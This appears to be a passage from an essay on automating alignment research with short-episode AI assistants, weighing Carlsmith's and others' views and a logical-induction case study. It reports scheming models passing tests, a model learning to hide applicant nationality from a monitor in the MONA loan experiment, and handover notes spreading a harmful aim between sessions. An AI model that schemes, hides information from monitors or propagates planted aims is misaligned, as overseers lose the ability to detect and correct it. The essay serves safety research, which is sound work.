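One such task in alignment is deciding what a test result reveals about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining many results into an overall estimate of risk. Suppose developers think there is an even chance that a model is scheming. An honest model would pass all ten of their tests, and a schemer would have a 50 percent chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, so that any model would pass. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is still about 9 percent. These invented figures show how an overall conclusion can be badly wrong even when every individual result is reported correctly.

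Bowkis and colleagues expect people to find it harder to catch such errors in AI-generated research than in human research. If developers train a model to satisfy human reviewers, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The model may also make mistakes that no person would make, so nobody looks for them. For example, it might reveal a test to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and they may produce far more research than people can read carefully.

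Other sciences often recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. With a sufficiently capable AI system, developers might discover a mistake only after deployment, when it could be too late to correct.

This is also a problem for those who hope to divide hard judgements into small steps. Bowkis and colleagues think division helps if each step is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment. Some steps will themselves be fuzzy, such as deciding how relevant one experiment is. Somebody must also combine the answers, and no existing method does this satisfactorily when the answers share hidden assumptions.

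### Starting with the work that people can check

Carlsmith shares much of this concern but is more hopeful. He expects people to judge empirical alignment research about as well as they judge physics or biology, where they have a fairly strong record. He would therefore automate that research first, then use it to improve methods for judging everything else.

For example, automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on how well people judge difficult questions with AI help. They could also study whether good behaviour carries over from easier problems to harder ones. If people can judge problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, researchers can train a model on level 1 and see how it does on level 2, as a guide to what would happen at level 3. Studying the inner workings of models might also show whether a model is trying to give a good answer or only one that people will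 like.

The results on the ten measurable failures give some support to the first stage of this plan. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. The comparison covers only the ten failures, and nobody has shown that this kind of success helps with conceptual questions.

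One reader of Carlsmith's argument doubted that good performance at levels 1 and 2, where people can recognise good research, would carry over to level 3, where they can't, because the model may only have learned to produce research that *looks* good to people. Christiano and his co-authors had the same difficulty in training an honest reporter. Bowkis and colleagues similarly object that researchers cannot confirm that good performance has carried over to a task if they cannot judge performance on that task.

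Another critic argued that empirical science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long a small molecule takes to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases it. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two figures, so to resolve the conflict, somebody has to suspect that one experiment measures something other than what the experimenters believe. Carlsmith agreed that this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that scientists could probably test the suspicion once an AI system had suggested it.

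The critic answered that this works only when the system finds something. If it reports that a theory lacks a key idea and says what the idea is, a researcher can usually check, but she can't check a report that nothing is missing, and the critic had seen models overlook serious confusions in his own theories. Carlsmith thought this was much like the problem of getting good suggestions in any field, such as a better design for a language model, and saw no reason for it to be worse in alignment. But an engineer who misses a better design can still measure how well her current one performs, while an alignment researcher who misses a confusion may not discover that her theory is wrong.

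Carlsmith also questions how much conceptual work requires AI help early on. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, assistants limited to short, checkable tasks could do much of the early work, even if they were poor at inventing concepts. He still expects conceptual research to be necessary later, on the way to safe superintelligence.

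### Whose judgement falls short?

The evidence so far suggests that poor judgement, whether the assistant's or the person's, limits AI assistance in conceptual work more than short episodes do. In the NeurIPS projects, the agents judged badly and the human experts judged well, so a better model alone might fix the problem. In the trust project, the human could judge the results but needed weeks to do it. Bowkis and colleagues fear cases where the experts are confidently wrong, and a better model could make those worse by producing more persuasive mistakes.

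The importance of private context is harder to judge. The agents in the NeurIPS projects began with ideas much like the original authors' but failed to develop them. The authors had spent months on their questions, and may have learned from failed attempts which results to distrust and which ideas deserved a better test. The agents had only the question and the published literature. They may have failed because they lacked this knowledge, or they may have been unable to use it even if they had been given it.

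An experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose could help separate these explanations. Researchers would give an agent the drafts, code and meeting notes from a completed project that is too recent to be in its training data, and compare how well the agent and people continue the work. They could give some agents only the question and others the full notes, and have some work in fresh one-hour sessions while others run for days. If full notes helped but longer sessions did not, the agents in the NeurIPS projects were probably missing context that the projects' authors could have written down.

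In a related proposal, one AI agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. The better its predictions, the less the condensed version has lost. Researchers could test a handover note the same way, though the test would only detect the loss of conclusions somebody had already reached, not the loss of a hunch about what to try next.

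## What limiting assistants to short episodes would cost

Limiting assistants to short episodes means losing whatever a longer-running assistant would have added. If thirty one-day assistants with good notes can do everything one assistant can do in a month, the only loss is the time spent reading and writing notes. But if only the longer-running assistant can work out what to try next, people have to do that part at human speed.

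In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that AI systems without long-term goals could do much of the useful alignment work. They could write papers that people judge over fairly short periods, run brief experiments, look for bugs and test security. This list doesn't include inventing a concept, so the history of logical induction is a harder test of his claim.

### A one-day assistant on logical induction

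Suppose Garrabrant had worked with AI assistants that each worked for one day and left only notes. They knew the mathematics of the time but not the answer, and were about as able as Demski or Taylor, so their only handicap was the time limit. Garrabrant himself remembered the whole project.

The division of labour below is a judgement, since nobody has tried it. "Both" means assistants do day-sized pieces while Garrabrant decides which ones are worth doing.

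| Step | Best guess | If private context matters little | If it matters a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a proposal | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Proposing the Benford test | Human | Both | Human |
| Finding an algorithm that passes it | Both | Assistant | Human |
| Deciding to combine the two goals | Human | Both | Human |
| Defining inductive coherence | Both | Assistant | Human |
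| Finding an algorithm for it | Assistant | Assistant | Both |
| Passing the harder test, including the lemma | Assistant | Assistant | Both |
| Seeing that one criterion covers both goals | Human | Both | Human |
| Proving the core result | Assistant | Assistant | Both |
| Tidying the theory | Assistant | Assistant | Both |

Given a list of things that no sensible method should do, an assistant could probably have found the flaw in the 2013 proposal by trying small cases. Running an algorithm isn't enough to check it against the Benford test, because the test concerns what the algorithm's probabilities approach in the long run. The assistant would have to prove that the algorithm passes or construct a sequence of claims on which it fails, and it could do either without knowing why anyone wanted the test.

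An assistant could have proved Taylor's lemma on request or found it in her notes. Lorell and his collaborator already find language models good at that kind of search. The tidying is also easy to divide among assistants, since each can check or restate a single theorem.

The six-month search for an algorithm that passed the Benford test is a less clear case. Six months is about 125 working days. If each day's failure took 100 words to record, the log would reach 12,500 words, or roughly an hour's reading, so reading time would not stop the relay. But the log might leave out the sense that one failure had come close, and Garrabrant might need that to decide what to try next.

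### Choosing the subgoals

Garrabrant writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that his first version of the Benford test was ugly in several ways, such as requiring a probability for only one sentence each day. He used first digits to make the problem concrete, but he was thinking more broadly about claims that look random to any fast program. An assistant that saw only the first version might have spent its day on the defects and missed the idea behind the test.

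Carlsmith offers a way to delegate even this kind of choice. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and optimises only for the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise a good next step, she may reach her goal even though she could not have planned the steps herself. An assistant could have proposed twenty subgoals in a day for Garrabrant to choose from, and he would have needed his private context only to recognise a good one. Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people even to check.

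The gambler criterion would have been easy to check. If Garrabrant had asked for a single condition that implied both limit coherence and passing the Benford test, an assistant could have tried dozens of candidates in a day, attempting both proofs for each. But he had been looking for a single algorithm that satisfied both, and realising that he should look for a condition instead may have been most of the insight. The best guess is therefore that he would still have had to take this step himself.

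By a rough estimate, limiting assistants to one-day episodes might have made the project eight months longer than it would have been with an assistant that could remember all of it. The search for a passing algorithm took about six months, combining the goals took ten, and the tidying took six, for a total of 22. Suppose one-day assistants had cut the first and last periods to a month each, leaving 12 months. If an assistant that could remember the whole project had also cut the middle period to two months, the total would have been four.

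If private context matters little, one-day assistants could shorten the middle period as much as unrestricted ones, and the restriction would add almost no time. If private context matters a lot, one-day assistants might save only three months of tidying. The work would then take 19 months, 15 more than without the restriction.

Removing the restriction helps only if the longer-running assistant is good at choosing subgoals. There is a real possibility that it isn't, since the agents in the NeurIPS projects gave up their most ambitious aims with days left.

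### Would capabilities research lose as much?

Soares's worry about serial time depends on whether alignment research needs more long-running thought than capabilities research. If it does, limiting assistants in both fields to short episodes will slow alignment more.

Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment and capabilities research each have ten years of work left at human speed, and that assistants do any suitable work ten times faster. If 40 percent of alignment research is unsuitable for short episodes, the work takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years. If only 10 percent of capabilities research is unsuitable, the work takes 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 years. Alignment research would then finish 2.7 years after capabilities research, although the two would have finished together without assistants. They would also finish together if the unsuitable share were the same in both fields.

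One commenter asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building AGI. If AGI also needs a series of new insights, researchers who speed up only the parallel part of capabilities research may hardly bring it closer. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks few such insights remain. Another commenter thought AGI might need only larger versions of existing systems and experiments with tweaks. A reader of Carlsmith's later essay on automating alignment research expected AGI to need a new kind of learning algorithm. Nobody in these discussions had a way to measure how serial the remaining work is.

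In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that AI research has limits of this kind too. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to growth models in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

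Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is experiment time. Some computations must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. He still expects automation to speed up research greatly, but how much depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. He notes that hardly anyone has studied this, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

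So capabilities research may be more serial than Soares assumes. But waiting for an experiment does not require an assistant to remember anything. One assistant can start a training run and write down its purpose, and another can read the result a week later. In conceptual research, the steps that must come in order are mostly thoughts. A fast AI system could get through such a chain sooner than a person if it could follow the whole chain, but a restriction that leaves the chain to a person keeps it at human speed. Trammell's argument makes the two fields look more alike in serial length, but not necessarily in how much short episodes would hinder them.

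The difference between alignment and capabilities research probably lies mainly in the conceptual part of alignment. The restriction should hold back experimental alignment research about as much as capabilities research, which, as Carlsmith points out, also takes creativity and judgement about which experiments to run. But he agreed with a commenter that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate. The commenter argued that objective measures such as revenue eventually show whether capabilities research has worked, and that researchers can usually try again after a failure.

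A developer may not be able to set episode length separately for alignment and capabilities research. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries that one organisation's plan to automate alignment research will produce a lot of capabilities progress, because an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are such similar goals. If he is right, a developer who builds a long-running assistant for alignment will also have built most of one for capabilities. In the invented example, if the restriction is lifted in both fields and assistants can then do everything, each field finishes in one year. Alignment no longer falls behind, but the more powerful systems also arrive 0.9 years sooner. If a developer restricts its alignment assistants while its competitors run capabilities assistants without the restriction, alignment finishes 3.6 years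 after capabilities.

### Notes can carry an aim as well as a project

The best way to reduce these losses is to write better notes. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports that AI agents on long tasks often repeat actions that have already failed, lose track of requirements and drift away from earlier discoveries. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes how a written record of goals reduces drift. In systems with several agents, a shared record of goals can also help them coordinate their actions.

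In a research relay, the fortieth assistant is useful only if it has notes on what the project is trying to achieve and which approaches the first 39 have ruled out. With those notes, however, the assistants together pursue one aim for 40 days, which is part of what limiting each assistant to a short episode was meant to prevent. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people because new instances can start with the same context and share their logs. Shared context and logs could also spread an unwanted aim.

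In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to give one session a harmful aim. They found that a later session with no harmful aim of its own sometimes acted on the one left in the earlier session's notes. Notes can also cause trouble when no session has a harmful aim. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines agents that overgeneralise preferences and procedures from harmless interactions. In a research project, if a supervisor asks for a formal definition in one lemma, a later assistant might treat this as a general rule and stop recording informal doubts.

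People can reduce the danger by reading the notes, but the notes that help most may be too long to read. If twenty assistants each leave ten pages a day, a supervisor who spends two minutes on a page needs almost seven hours to read them all.

Notes about conceptual research can also be hard to judge. A valuable note might read, "Don't give up on the betting idea, even though the first version failed." The reason may be a hunch that the writer cannot explain, so a supervisor cannot easily tell good research judgement from a mistake or an attempt to steer the project. If she allowed only claims that somebody can check, she would lose the hunches that conceptual work may need most.

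### Limits on training and limits on use

A developer can limit how long an assistant works at a time, or how far ahead its training rewards it for looking. Carlsmith calls the second period the "incentivized episode", meaning the period whose consequences training directly pressures a model to consider.

An episode of work and an incentivized episode can differ greatly in length. In the experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues, each stretch of reasoning was a short episode of work, but the reward depended on the final answer. The incentivized episode therefore covered all the stretches, and training could favour anything in the carried-over text that helped later stretches. Conversely, a developer could train a model only on one-day tasks and then use it for a year, with notes passing from one day to the next.

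Carlsmith is mainly concerned with training. He thinks that rewarding a model for what happens over a month makes longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences, even though such training doesn't directly push it to care about the following century. His view rests partly on an intuition that he says he cannot justify.

Short training tasks do not remove the risk entirely. Carlsmith notes that developers might reward each short task by how much they expect it to help with a distant result. If this works, the model may come to care about the result itself. Because the developers' estimates will be imprecise, they may not know exactly which long-term goal they have instilled.

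In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a method that uses such estimates. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it, and credits each action with the rewards it leads to later. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects the step to be. The overseer's estimate must not depend on what the step actually leads to.

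Suppose a misleading note lowers a model's score by 1 point today but raises it by 5 points tomorrow. Ordinary training gives the note a total of 4 points, so the model learns to write it. Under the DeepMind method, the note scores −1 unless the overseer mistakenly approves of it.

In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application and then used its own version to accept or reject the applicant. Nationality affected how well loans performed, but the model was not supposed to use it, and a monitor checked the text for references to it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its rewrite, but with the DeepMind method it did not. The experiment is a handover with only two steps, and it suggests that limits on training can make handover notes more trustworthy.

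The method removes an incentive to follow harmful plans, but a model might still follow one for reasons that this training did not create, or learn to impress the overseer. The model may also perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. That could be a serious loss if conceptual research resembles tsvibt's knotted yarn.

Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer take a long time over each estimate, and even run a whole research project first, but the overseer cannot wait to see whether the model's own idea works. When they let approval depend on outcomes, the model could again learn harmful multi-step plans. An assistant trained without outcome-based approval would therefore have to learn which framings are promising from people's judgement rather than from its own successes and failures.

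If a developer keeps training tasks short and does not train on the results of whole projects, persistent notes do not change which behavior training rewards, so that reason for limiting assistants to short episodes still holds. People can also still read, correct or delete the notes between episodes, though this helps only if they have time and can understand them. But the argument that a short-lived assistant cannot take part in a long plan no longer holds, because its successors can continue the plan from the notes.

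Most of the steps the table gives to assistants also suit short training tasks, because an overseer can reward a correct proof or a valid counterexample without guessing what it will lead to. To train an assistant to choose subgoals, however, the overseer has to base the reward on a prediction about the rest of the project. DeepMind's method permits this, but Carlsmith thinks it could give the assistant longer-term goals.
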